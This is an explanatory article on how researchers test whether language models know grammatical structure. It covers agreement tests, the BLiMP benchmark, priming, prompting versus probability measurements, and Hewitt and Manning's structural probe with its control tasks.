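# What it means for a language model to know linguistic structure

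## Language models, grammar and the question of knowledge

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text, most often to the next word given the words before it. Linguists and computer scientists have spent at least a decade asking how much grammar these networks learn. They tend to describe their results in terms of knowledge, saying that a model "knows" subject-verb agreement, "encodes" syntax or "represents" grammatical number. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and concludes that these models encode a nontrivial amount of syntactic knowledge.

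Hardly anyone disputes that language models write fluently. In *Language Models as Models of Language*, Millière (2024) observes that large models almost never make grammatical mistakes, but that this does not show what they have learned, because a network that had absorbed enough common constructions from its enormous training data might write just as well. The dispute is over what it means to say that a model "knows" grammar, beyond saying that its sentences are grammatical, and over what evidence would support that claim.

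### What a language model computes

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens are close to whole words, so "word" here means either. The network turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every word from the vectors in the layer below. Researchers call the numbers produced during these computations activations.

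For grammar, the important part of a layer is self-attention. At each word, a component called an attention head computes a weight for each word up to that point and mixes their vectors in proportion to the weights. Information about one word can therefore reach the vector of another, however many words separate them. Millière explains that when the next word is a verb, a head may give a high weight to the verb's subject, even if the subject is much earlier in the sentence.

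The network uses the top layer's vector for the last word to compute a probability for every item in its vocabulary. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, while "of" and "wasn't" get very low probabilities. To generate text, a program draws one word according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the network again. Other models fill in a missing word using the words on both sides of it. The best known is Google's BERT, from 2018. It and its variants account for 58% of the results that Graichen and colleagues collected, so much of the evidence about grammar comes from models older and far smaller than those behind today's chatbots.

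Programmers once wrote grammars into systems that processed language. For SHRDLU, a 1971 program that carried out typed commands in a simulated world of toy blocks, Terry Winograd supplied rules for breaking English sentences into their parts. A language model's behaviour depends instead on its parameters, the adjustable numbers that describe the connections in its network, and nobody writes a grammar into it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains how parameters get their values. They start out random. The model predicts the next word of a passage, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the correct word slightly more probable, and the cycle repeats trillions of times.

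Developers usually then train the model to follow instructions, give the kind of answer people prefer and solve problems with checkable solutions. The training text may well include grammar books, but no one builds a list of nouns, a definition of "subject" or a rule of agreement into the computation at any stage.

A researcher with access to a model's parameters can read every number in the network and every activation for a given sentence, but these numbers alone do not explain how the model works. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us".

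### Structure and word order

An English verb in the present tense agrees in number with its subject, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because its subject, "keys", is plural, even though the closest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used this sentence to explain why agreement is a good test for a neural network. A noun like "cabinet", which stands between the subject and the verb and differs in number from the subject, is called an attractor.

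Linguists account for the pattern by hierarchical structure. Words form phrases, and phrases sit inside larger phrases, which parentheses can show:

(The keys (to (the cabinet))) (are (on (the table)))

Every phrase has a head, the word that determines what kind of phrase it is. In the subject "the keys to the cabinet", the head is "keys", and "cabinet" is two levels further down. Agreement depends on this grouping, because a verb takes the number of its subject's head. The distance between the head and the verb doesn't matter, so the verb is still "are" when "in the hall beside the kitchen" is added after "cabinet".

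A rule based only on word order does not refer to phrases. The simplest such rule, "Agree with the nearest noun before the verb", wrongly gives "is" after "The keys to the cabinet". "Agree with the first noun" works there but fails on "In the cabinet the keys are safe". Two sentence openings from Linzen and colleagues rule out any rule that uses only the sequence of nouns, however complex. The next verb must be plural after "The toys of the boy", because its subject is "toys", but singular after "The toys that the boy", as in "The toys that the boy likes". Both openings have the same nouns in the same order, but replacing "of" with "that" changes the structure and therefore the form of the verb.

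Everyday text seldom separates the two kinds of rule, because most sentences are short and the subject is often right next to its verb. Linzen and colleagues cut Wikipedia sentences off before a verb and trained a small network to guess whether the verb would be singular or plural from only the common nouns, in order. The network received none of the words that mark how a sentence is structured, yet it was wrong in only 4.2% of cases. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, its error rate rose to 46.4%, close to chance. A model can therefore score above 95% on ordinary English with hardly any grasp of structure, so researchers look for or write sentences like the one about the keys instead of counting mistakes in running text.

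### Competence and performance

People make agreement errors too. In *Broken Agreement*, the psychologists Bock and Miller (1991) had speakers complete sentence fragments chosen to provoke these errors, and they give "The cost of the improvements have not yet been estimated" as an example of one. Such a mistake hardly shows that the speaker doesn't know how English agreement works, and the same person will often notice it on reading the sentence back.

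The usual distinction, from Noam Chomsky's *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), is between competence, the speaker's knowledge of the language, and performance, the actual use of language in concrete situations. Memory limits, distraction and slips affect performance, so a recording of natural speech, with its false starts and changes of plan, is only indirect evidence of what the speaker knows. A failure to understand a sentence can also be attributed to performance. Most people cannot make sense of "The cat that the dog that the man fed chased meowed", but many linguists in Chomsky's tradition hold that the rules of English permit it and that the difficulty comes from limited working memory.

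Chomsky holds that every speaker has internalised a generative grammar, an explicit system of rules that assigns a structure to each of an infinite range of sentences. Speakers can understand and judge sentences they have never met before, which they could not do with only a memorised stock of sentences. Chomsky counts this competence as knowledge even though few speakers could state the rules. In his view, most of the mental processes involved lie far beyond even potential consciousness, and speakers can be mistaken about their own grammar. He compares this to vision, where a theory has to explain what a person sees and the mechanisms behind it, and the person's own account of the process is at best a piece of evidence. Philosophers use the term tacit knowledge for knowledge that guides behaviour though the knower cannot put it into words.

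Chomsky cautions that a generative grammar characterises what a speaker knows and is not a model of a speaker or a hearer. It leaves open the steps by which anyone produces or interprets a sentence. Finding that a network arrives at "are" without deriving the sentence rule by rule would therefore not by itself show that the network lacks the competence. Chomsky did, however, expect a reasonable model of language use to contain the grammar as a basic component, because the grammar is supposed to describe something real in the speaker's mind and not just summarise behaviour.

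Many linguists reject the sharp division. Those who take a usage-based approach think that what Chomsky calls competence grows out of performance. If they are right, a system that learns from recorded usage is closer to a human learner than it would otherwise seem. It is also unclear how to apply the two terms to a network, which does not tire or lose its train of thought. Millière suggests that one of the closer analogues to such lapses is competition between circuits, which are sets of network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One circuit might carry the number of "keys" forward to the verb while another responds to "cabinet". If the wrong circuit prevailed, the model would rank "is" above "are" despite having the capacity to get the verb right.

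A critic who counted that slip against the model's competence but forgave Bock and Miller's speakers for theirs would be using a double standard. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias anthropofabulation, which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a researcher reports that a model knows subject-verb agreement. The report might be about the output alone. Given the opening "The keys to the cabinet", the model assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is":

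P(are | The keys to the cabinet) > P(is | The keys to the cabinet)

and it does the same across a large number of comparable sentences.

It might instead be about whether the activations contain the information that the subject is plural. The vector for "keys" almost certainly does, since being plural is part of what distinguishes "keys" from "key". The vector for "cabinet" is more interesting, because "cabinet" is singular and a left-to-right model computes its prediction of the verb from that vector. If it also carries the plural number of the subject, some layer must have brought the information there.

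Or the researcher may be making a causal claim, that the model relies on this information when it predicts the verb. If so, changing "plural" to "singular" inside the network, while leaving the words of the sentence alone, should shift probability from "are" to "is". A model can contain information without using it. Millière describes work in which researchers deleted linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from a model's activations. They found that deleting information that was easy to read out did not always change the model's predictions much.

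The strongest claim is that the model follows the linguist's rule. It makes the verb agree with "keys" because "keys" is the head of the subject, and it would make the verb agree with the head in any other sentence. This claim could be false even if all the weaker ones are true of this sentence. "Keys" is also the first noun, so a network that stored the number of the first noun and used it at the verb would assign the right probabilities, contain the right information and depend on that information. Telling the two rules apart requires sentences in which the head of the subject is not the first noun.

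### Methods and positions

Researchers test these claims with behavioural tests, probes and interventions. In a behavioural test, they compare the probabilities that a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and to an ungrammatical one that differs from it in a single respect. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a linguistic property, such as the number of the subject, from the model's activations. In an intervention, researchers change the activations and observe how this affects the output. Graichen and colleagues cite an experiment on Google's Gemma 2B in which changing the activations while the model processed Spanish sentences flipped the number of the verb it predicted. A behavioural test can show that the model assigns a higher probability to the right verb, and a probe can show that the subject's number can be recovered from its activations, but only an intervention can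 show that the model uses that information. By Graichen and colleagues' count, only 19% of studies intervene, so there is much more evidence about what models output and what information they contain than about what information they use.

Researchers and philosophers disagree about what a language model must satisfy to count as knowing any grammar. On the behavioural view, a reliable preference for grammatical sentences over ungrammatical ones is enough. On the encoding view, the knowledge lies in the model's internal states, and the test is whether a probe can recover grammatical structure from them. Defenders of the use view object that information in the activations represents nothing for the model unless the model relies on it. The tacit knowledge view, which goes back to the philosopher Martin Davies, requires a single internal cause behind the correct verb forms in many different sentences.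 On the real-patterns view, a grammar can truly describe a network because it captures real regularities in what the network does, even if no part of the network corresponds to any of the rules. Sceptics hold that a system trained to predict text has at best a model of how people use a language, which is not the same as knowing the language.

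## The behavioural view: knowledge shown by preferring grammatical sentences

People judge how well others know a language by how they use it. A teacher can check whether a pupil has learned English agreement by listening to the pupil talk or setting an exercise, without needing a brain scan. Linguists also rely on behaviour. *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019) notes that generative linguists measure competence mainly through acceptability judgments, in which speakers say whether a sentence sounds right.

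The behavioural view applies this standard to language models, by which a model that reliably prefers grammatical sentences knows grammar, whatever goes on inside it. Suppose neuroscientists discovered that English speakers make verbs agree with their subjects by some method no linguist had imagined. Nobody would conclude that English speakers had never known how agreement works. If almost no discovery about the brain would show that people lack this knowledge, it is hard to see why a discovery about a network should show that a model lacks it when the model performs just as well. The philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that rival rules can fit the same behaviour, but that is as true of people as of models.

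To count as knowledge, the preference for grammatical sentences must extend to sentences the model has never seen, including some on which a simple rule gives the wrong answer. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, criticise one well-known behavioural test, but they accept that a model may as well have syntactic structure, for practical purposes, if it solves problems that only a system with that structure could solve. Much of the argument over behavioural evidence is about whether any actual test contains such problems.

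### Scoring a minimal pair

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one respect, one grammatical and one not. Suppose that after "The keys to the cabinet" a model gives "are" a probability of 0.12 and "is" a probability of 0.03 (both numbers are invented). The model passes because it gives "are" the higher probability. It would also pass with probabilities of 0.00012 and 0.00003, since only their order matters. Its accuracy is the percentage of pairs it gets right, and guessing gives 50%.

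Researchers often compare whole sentences instead. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" and "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" begin with the same five words, so those factors cancel:

P(sentence with "are") / P(sentence with "is") = (0.12 / 0.03) × (P("on the table" after "are") / P("on the table" after "is"))

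If "on the table" has a probability of 0.02 after "are" and 0.016 after "is", the ratio is 4 × 1.25 = 5, and the model again passes. Many papers report surprisal, the negative logarithm of a probability. In base 2, "are" has a surprisal of about 3.1 bits here and "is" about 5.1, so the wrong verb is 2 bits more surprising.

The comparison has to be between near-identical sentences because probability alone is a poor guide to grammar. Longer sentences and sentences with rarer words are less probable, so a model might well give "The keys is here" a higher probability than a grammatical sentence full of rare words. Length and vocabulary are nearly constant within a minimal pair, so most of the difference in probability comes from the grammar.

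### From Wikipedia sentences to BLiMP

Linzen and colleagues applied this kind of test to neural networks in 2016. Besides the network that saw only nouns, they trained one on all the words before the verb. It was an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. They trained it specifically to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural, and it was wrong in only 0.83% of cases, rising to 17.6% in cases with four attractors. When they instead trained an LSTM to predict the next word and compared the probabilities it gave the two verb forms, it did worse than chance on the hardest sentences. They concluded that next-word prediction does not give a network enough signal to learn agreement.

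Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) overturned that conclusion about two years later in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They trained better-tuned LSTMs on next-word prediction alone and got good results on long-distance agreement. They also dealt with a weakness in the earlier test. A network could get the verb right in "dogs in the neighbourhood often bark" without using syntax, because dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. So they replaced every noun, verb, adjective and adverb with a random word of the same grammatical form. "It presents the case for marriage equality and states" became "It stays the shuttle for honesty insurance and finds". The new sentence is meaningless, but its last verb must still be "finds", not "find".

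For comparison, they tested a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short word sequences and cannot look back more than four words. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Language | LSTM, real sentences | LSTM, nonsense | 5-gram model, nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 92.1 | 85.5 | 52.8 |
| English | 81.0 | 74.1 | 43.4 |
| Hebrew | 94.7 | 80.8 | 61.7 |
| Russian | 96.1 | 88.8 | 56.8 |

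The LSTMs were less accurate when meaning could not help them, so they had been using it, but they still did much better than the 5-gram model. In Italian they were not far behind native speakers choosing between the same verb forms. The English figures are the least reliable because they rest on only 41 original sentences, some of them ambiguous. Gulordava and colleagues also found that LSTMs that were better at predicting ordinary text were better at agreement, which suggests that a network has to learn some grammar to predict well. Transformers soon did better still. Millière reports that BERT was close to perfect on the kind of sentences Linzen and colleagues had used, even those with several attractors.

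Agreement is one small part of grammar. BLiMP, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, covers twelve areas of English with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. Warstadt and colleagues created the pairs by writing templates, which a program filled from a vocabulary of over 3,000 words. The table shows the percentage of pairs that a 5-gram model, OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and individual people got right in eight of the areas.

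| Area | Acceptable | Unacceptable | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. | 79.5 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
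| Binding (what a pronoun can refer to) | Carlos said that Lori helped him. | Carlos said that Lori helped himself. | 64.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 |
| Filler-gap dependencies (a displaced phrase and its gap) | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. | 60.2 | 81.3 | 86.9 |
| Islands (limits on where the gap can be) | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
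| Negative polarity (words like "ever") | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Quantifiers | No boy knew fewer than six guys. | No boy knew at most six guys. | 53.5 | 71.3 | 86.6 |

The human scores come from crowd workers who earned 25 cents for every five pairs. A single worker agreed with the benchmark 88.6% of the time, and the majority answer of twenty workers agreed 96.4% of the time. A model that scores 90% has done better than a single worker did on a dull task, but this doesn't show that it knows English better than people do.

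*BLiMPPI* (2026), a benchmark of polarity items in many languages, reports results for open models much larger than GPT-2, both on its own pairs and on those of MultiBLiMP, an earlier set of agreement pairs. In Dutch, Google's Gemma 27B got 97.6% of the agreement pairs and 95.8% of the polarity items right, while Meta's Llama 70B got 97.7% and 94.9%. But large models don't always score well or beat smaller ones. OLMo 32B got only 68.7% of the same Dutch polarity items right, and in Icelandic a small model trained only on that language beat Llama 70B at agreement, by 98.4% to 91.0%.

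Some of the hard areas are still difficult, at least for smaller models. On *BLiMP-RO* (2026), which covers 50 phenomena in Romanian, Romanian models score highly overall but still have trouble with binding and with moving phrases out of clauses. In models trained on text and video captions meant for children, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each doubling produced a similar gain.

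### The evidence across 337 articles

The 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues gives the widest view of these results. They found 636 candidate articles by searching Google Scholar and following the references in six earlier reviews. They dropped those that studied other kinds of network or did not test syntactic knowledge, and kept 337 from before August 2025. For each article they recorded 32 facts, such as the models, languages and constructions tested, which gave 3,074 separate results in total.

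Twenty-five of the articles report English BLiMP scores. The average over all models, many of them small, is 72%. The best model matches or beats the human scores in seven of the eleven areas compared, and only eight of the 368 results by area fall below the baseline. The median model scores above 85% in every type of agreement, but below 75% on binding, verbs and their objects, polarity items, quantifiers, islands, and verbs like "seem" and "try". Graichen and colleagues describe this as a divide between formal syntax, which models handle well, and constructions where syntax interacts with meaning.

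Models that do well in one area tend to do well in the others. Graichen and colleagues ranked the models in each area and compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.58, which they interpret as a sign of a general syntactic ability. The same pattern would also appear if models learned each construction separately and bigger models with more training text learned more of them, so the rankings alone cannot show that there is a single ability.

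Outside the benchmarks, they gathered 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies of 113 languages. They sorted the languages by how much digital text and software supports them, and accuracy was about 7 percentage points higher with each step up the scale. Agreement and parts of speech again came out easier than average, though one multilingual study supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

The review also counts studies that look inside models. Probes recovered syntactic information from the activations in 85% of the 147 studies that used them, and 79% of the 140 studies of internal mechanisms reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. These figures reflect each article's own conclusions, and researchers are more likely to publish positive results than negative ones. The probing studies also succeeded about equally often for every construction, although models perform much better on some constructions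 than on others. Finding syntactic information inside a model is therefore weak evidence of how well the model will do on a test.

All of these averages depend heavily on BERT and its variants, and on English, which is the only language in 69% of the articles and appears in 91% of them. There is very strong evidence that models choose the right verb in English, but not much evidence about how they handle islands in languages with little text online.

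### Passing without syntax

A high score is weak evidence of syntactic knowledge if a system with no syntax could get it too. An experiment on priming shows how easily this can happen. People tend to reuse and expect sentence structures they have recently encountered. After reading several sentences like "The boy threw the ball to the dog", they expect "The lawyer sent the letter to the client" more than "The lawyer sent the client the letter". Because the sentences they read share few words with the one they expect, psychologists infer that the mind treats them as alike in structure.

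Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen (2019), in *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations*, adapted the method to 75 LSTMs. They took a fully trained model, trained it a little more on 20 sentences with one structure, X, and measured how this changed its surprisal at 50 new sentences with a structure Y:

effect of X on Y = surprisal at Y before the extra training − surprisal at Y after it

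A positive number means that the X sentences made the Y sentences less surprising. Surprise can drop more for structures that start out very surprising, so Prasad and colleagues corrected for the starting level. They used five kinds of relative clause, as in "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the beautiful country". They also used two kinds of sentence with nearly the same words but no relative clause, such as "The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the beautiful country".

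Each structure primed itself more than it primed the others. Relative clauses also primed other kinds of relative clause more than they primed the sentences with "and". No single word marks all five kinds of relative clause, but they all have a gap, a place where a noun is understood without being there. Prasad and colleagues inferred that the models track gaps, an abstract property of the sentence.

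Kodner and Gupta then gave the same test to two systems that should have failed it. One was an n-gram model based only on sequences of up to four words. For the other, they scrambled the words of every sentence in the original LSTMs' extra training, which kept the vocabulary but destroyed the syntax. Both systems passed, and in each, six of the seven structures primed themselves more than they primed the others. Kodner and Gupta suggest two reasons. Some structures contain distinctive word sequences, such as "that the", which is common in one kind of relative clause and never occurs in another. And because the sentences all had to make sense, those with the same structure tended to use similar kinds of words.

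The effects were weaker than in the original experiment, so syntax may still explain part of the original result. Kodner and Gupta answer that Prasad and colleagues never set a minimum effect size, so Prasad and colleagues could have drawn the same conclusion from the n-gram model's numbers. Kodner and Gupta also think that word order and vocabulary together would account for the full effect, but they did not build a system that combines the two and reproduces it. The LSTMs may well have been tracking gaps, but the priming test can't show this because systems with no access to gaps also pass.

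The nonsense sentences of Gulordava and colleagues are a much better test by this standard, since the 5-gram model was near chance on most of them. BLiMP is a mixed case because the 5-gram model scores 61.2% overall but nearly 80% on irregular forms, which often depend on neighbouring words. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that BLiMP's templates often produce sentences that have implausible meanings and vary little in structure. Warstadt and colleagues had already acknowledged odd sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers", but argued that both sentences of a pair are equally odd, so the difference in probability still comes from the grammar. That answers the complaint about meaning but not the one about variety, and a lack of variety makes it easier for a model to succeed by a shortcut.

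New test sentences sometimes reveal that a model was relying on a shortcut. Millière describes how Lee and Schuster tested GPT-2 on reflexive pronouns after verbs like "tell" and "promise". In "The girl told the boys to behave themselves", the pronoun refers to the nearest noun, and GPT-2 was almost always right on such sentences. In "The girl promised the boys to behave herself", the pronoun refers to the girl, and GPT-2 fell to chance because it tended to follow the nearest noun. Anyone who had tested only "tell" would have credited the model with a rule it didn't have. Experiments on how networks learn to form questions have the same problem. A defender of the behavioural view can accept these results and reply that behavioural tests need better-chosen sentences.

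### Nested clauses

A model's failures can also mislead us about what it knows. In "The keys that the man holds are red", the subject and verb "the man holds" come between the subject "the keys" and its verb "are". Many linguists regard such nesting as the best evidence that human language is recursive, meaning that a phrase can contain another phrase of the same type, without any fixed limit. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on such sentences and found that the largest made almost no mistakes.

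Lakretz and colleagues then added three words to the inner clause, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red". The models still did better than chance on the outer verb, "are", even though it was further from its subject. On the inner verb they fell below chance in one condition, where the first noun was plural, the second singular and the third plural. After "The keys that the man near the cabinets", they usually gave "hold" a higher probability than "holds". Random guessing would be right half the time, so something was biasing the models towards the wrong verb. Either plural noun, "keys" or "cabinets", could have been responsible. In an earlier experiment with similar sentences in Italian, people also found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they stayed above chance. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that transformers fall short at recursive processing.

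Andrew Lampinen replied, as Millière recounts, that the people and the models had been tested under different conditions. The people had received instructions, worked through examples and been told when they were wrong, while the models had received only the test sentence. Lampinen gave Chinchilla, a larger model from DeepMind, several example sentences before each test sentence, and it did better than the people even in the hardest condition. He also reexamined the human data and found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they saw the difficult structures.

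The examples may have taught Chinchilla the construction and so hidden a gap in its knowledge. But the training may also have taught the people, in which case their scores are no better as evidence of what they knew beforehand. If practice only brings out existing knowledge, it should count the same way for both. Chinchilla is a much stronger model than GPT-2, so its success does not show that GPT-2 had the ability, but it does remove the grounds for a general claim that transformers lack it.

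### Asking about grammar

Asking a model which word comes next is a different test from measuring the probabilities it assigns, though asking seems simpler. Hu and Levy (2023) explain the difference in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, using the sentence about the keys. One can give a model "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities of "is" and "are", or one can tell it that a sentence begins with those words and ask which word is most likely to come next. A model that answered perfectly would give each verb the same probability both times, but nothing in its training guarantees that. To answer the question, the model must apply its grammar and also report on the result, which Hu and Levy call a metalinguistic judgment.

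One study compared two ways of testing six models, three from Google and three from OpenAI. It measured the probabilities the models gave to sentences, and it also asked them whether each was a good sentence of English. The syntax part used 735 minimal pairs from BLiMP and a similar collection, with sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Measuring probabilities nearly always gave better results. The models did better when a question showed them both sentences than when they had to judge one alone. In general, the more a question differed from next-word prediction, the less well their answers matched their probabilities. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) makes the related point that the extra work of answering a question can hide what a small model is able to do.

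This is a problem for anyone who equates knowledge with behaviour, because the same model behaves in two ways that disagree. Hu and Levy propose treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers as its performance. The linguist Roni Katzir rejects this distinction for language models. A network does the same computation every time and extra time would not help it, so Katzir regards its mistakes as failures of competence. Reading probabilities from the output layer is also more like listening to a pupil talk than it may seem. A probability of 0.12 for "are" means that the model, run many times on the same opening, would write "are" about 12% of the time, so one measurement can replace a very large number of runs.

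The choice of method has reversed at least one result. Dentella and colleagues asked three versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatical, across eight constructions. According to Millière, the models performed poorly, though better than chance. They also changed their answers when asked again and tended to say yes, a bias people did not show. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024), in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, arranged the same sentences in minimal pairs and measured probabilities. The models they tested scored at or near perfect on most constructions. The exception was clauses nested in the middle of other clauses, where people were also near chance. The size of the difference in surprisal also predicted how people judged the sentences.

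Dentella and colleagues objected that nobody can measure such probabilities in a person, so the comparison is unfair. They added that, for people, grammaticality is a yes-or-no matter, while a minimal pair shows only which of two sentences is better. A model could indeed rank every pair correctly without drawing a line between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. But the crowd workers who checked BLiMP also chose between two sentences, and a consistent ranking over thousands of new pairs still needs an explanation, even if the model draws no such line.

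Newer models are much better at answering questions, and critics have made the questions harder. Murphy and colleagues, who argued that language models fail to capture fundamental principles of linguistic structure, told models to pretend that "glart" is a word for a group of alien creatures and also for the action of pleasing, then asked whether "Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts" is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that as professional linguists they aren't sure of the answer, because the question leaves open whether the verb takes an object and whether its subject is the one who pleases or the one who is pleased. They acknowledge that they picked an extreme example and don't recommend judging models by single questions, but they put this one to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model gave the answer Murphy and colleagues had intended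 and added that it might change if the verb worked differently from "please".

Futrell and Mahowald do not count this correct answer as proof that the model knows grammar, and would not have counted a wrong one as disproof. Many people would also answer the question incorrectly, and a model may answer questions about grammar with a different internal system from the one it uses to write.

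## The encoding view: structure that can be read from internal states

A behavioural test measures one choice in each sentence, and a model can make the right choice for the wrong reason. For example, GPT-2 seemed to have a rule for reflexive pronouns when researchers tested it on sentences with "tell", but sentences with "promise" suggested that it did not. On the encoding view, a model has learned a grammatical structure if a simple probe can recover that structure from the model's internal activations.

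The best argument for this view is that a trick that works on one test sentence can't make a syntax probe succeed. A model can choose "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" by matching the verb to the first noun. But a syntax probe has to use one formula to recover the links between all the words in thousands of sentences it wasn't trained on, and the number of the first noun doesn't help with that. The view also allows for errors, since a model might encode "keys" as the subject and still rank "is" above "are".

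### The structural probe

Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, designed the best-known probe of this kind. Its target is the dependency tree, a diagram that links each word to the word it depends on. In "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", a common analysis makes "keys" depend on "are", "to" on "keys" and "cabinet" on "to". On the other side of the verb, "on" depends on "are" and "table" on "on". Each "the" depends on its noun. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. Leaving out "the", the distances are:

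| | keys | to | cabinet | are | on | table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **keys** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **to** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| **cabinet** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **are** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **on** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **table** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

"Cabinet" is next to "are" in the sentence but three links away in the tree, while "keys" is four words away but one link away in the tree. As Hewitt and Manning point out, a network that encoded these tree distances could get agreement right despite attractors, because the subject is the noun closest to the verb in the tree.

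The probe consists of a single matrix, B. If h_i and h_j are the activation vectors of words i and j at some layer, then

predicted distance between i and j = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

which is the squared length of the difference between the two vectors after multiplication by B. Hewitt and Manning left the language model as it was and adjusted only B, using about 40,000 Wall Street Journal sentences for which they had the correct trees. For each sentence they added up the gaps between the true and predicted distances over all pairs of words, then divided by the square of the sentence's length so that long sentences would not dominate. Training made the total as small as possible.

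They used squared lengths because these worked better in practice. To see why squared lengths suit trees, suppose B maps "are" to the point (0, 0, 0), "keys" to (1, 0, 0), "to" to (1, 1, 0) and "cabinet" to (1, 1, 1). Each link is then a step of length 1, perpendicular to the others. The squared distance from "are" to "cabinet" is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, as in the table, whereas the ordinary distance is about 1.7.

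A program turns the predicted distances for a new sentence into a tree by connecting the closest words first, skipping any link that would close a loop, and stopping when it has connected every word. The score is the percentage of true links that the program finds. Besides BERT, Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo, an older model built from LSTMs.

| Source of the tree | True links found (%) |
|---|---|
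| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8 |
| Linking every word to the next one | 48.9 |
| Word vectors averaged with those of nearby words | 51.7 |
| ELMo's word vectors plus an untrained LSTM layer | 59.8 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 |

Nearly half of all links in English join neighbouring words, so a score of 50% means very little. The untrained layer is a more useful baseline, and BERT-large beats it by almost 23 points. A second probe used the squared length of Bh_i to predict how many links separate a word from the top of the tree. It found the top word in 90% of sentences with BERT-large, against 64% with the untrained layer. The matrix could reduce BERT-large's vectors from 1,024 numbers to 64 or 128 with hardly any loss of accuracy, so the tree seems to take up a small part of the space.

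Hewitt and Manning concluded that whole syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of these models' activations. Their hypothesis was deliberately strict, and they expected a deep neural network used as a probe to find more links. The probe's score also depends on the kind of tree, since linguists disagree about where some links go. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) reports that BERT and ELMo scored higher with one popular scheme for placing links than with a close rival in most languages.

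### Does the probe do the learning?

Hewitt and Manning trained their probe on 40,000 syntax trees, though BERT itself was trained without any. A powerful enough probe could learn grammar from those examples and use BERT's activations only to identify the words in the sentence, in which case its score would be evidence about the probe rather than BERT. The risk is greatest with properties that individual words tend to reveal. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) warns that a probe for grammatical categories may work mainly by identifying the word, because most words usually belong to one category.

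Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure the problem. Take a probe that labels each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same everywhere, so "cabinet" might always count as a past-tense verb. The language model cannot have learned these labels, so the probe can only succeed by memorising them. They defined

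selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A second control task, for dependency links, again used random assignment. Each word in the vocabulary was given one of three fixed rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. The results for ELMo's first layer show how much the type of probe matters. The simplest probes use only a matrix, and the others are small neural networks with a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

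| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Matrix only | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | Hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency links | Matrix only | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency links | Hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

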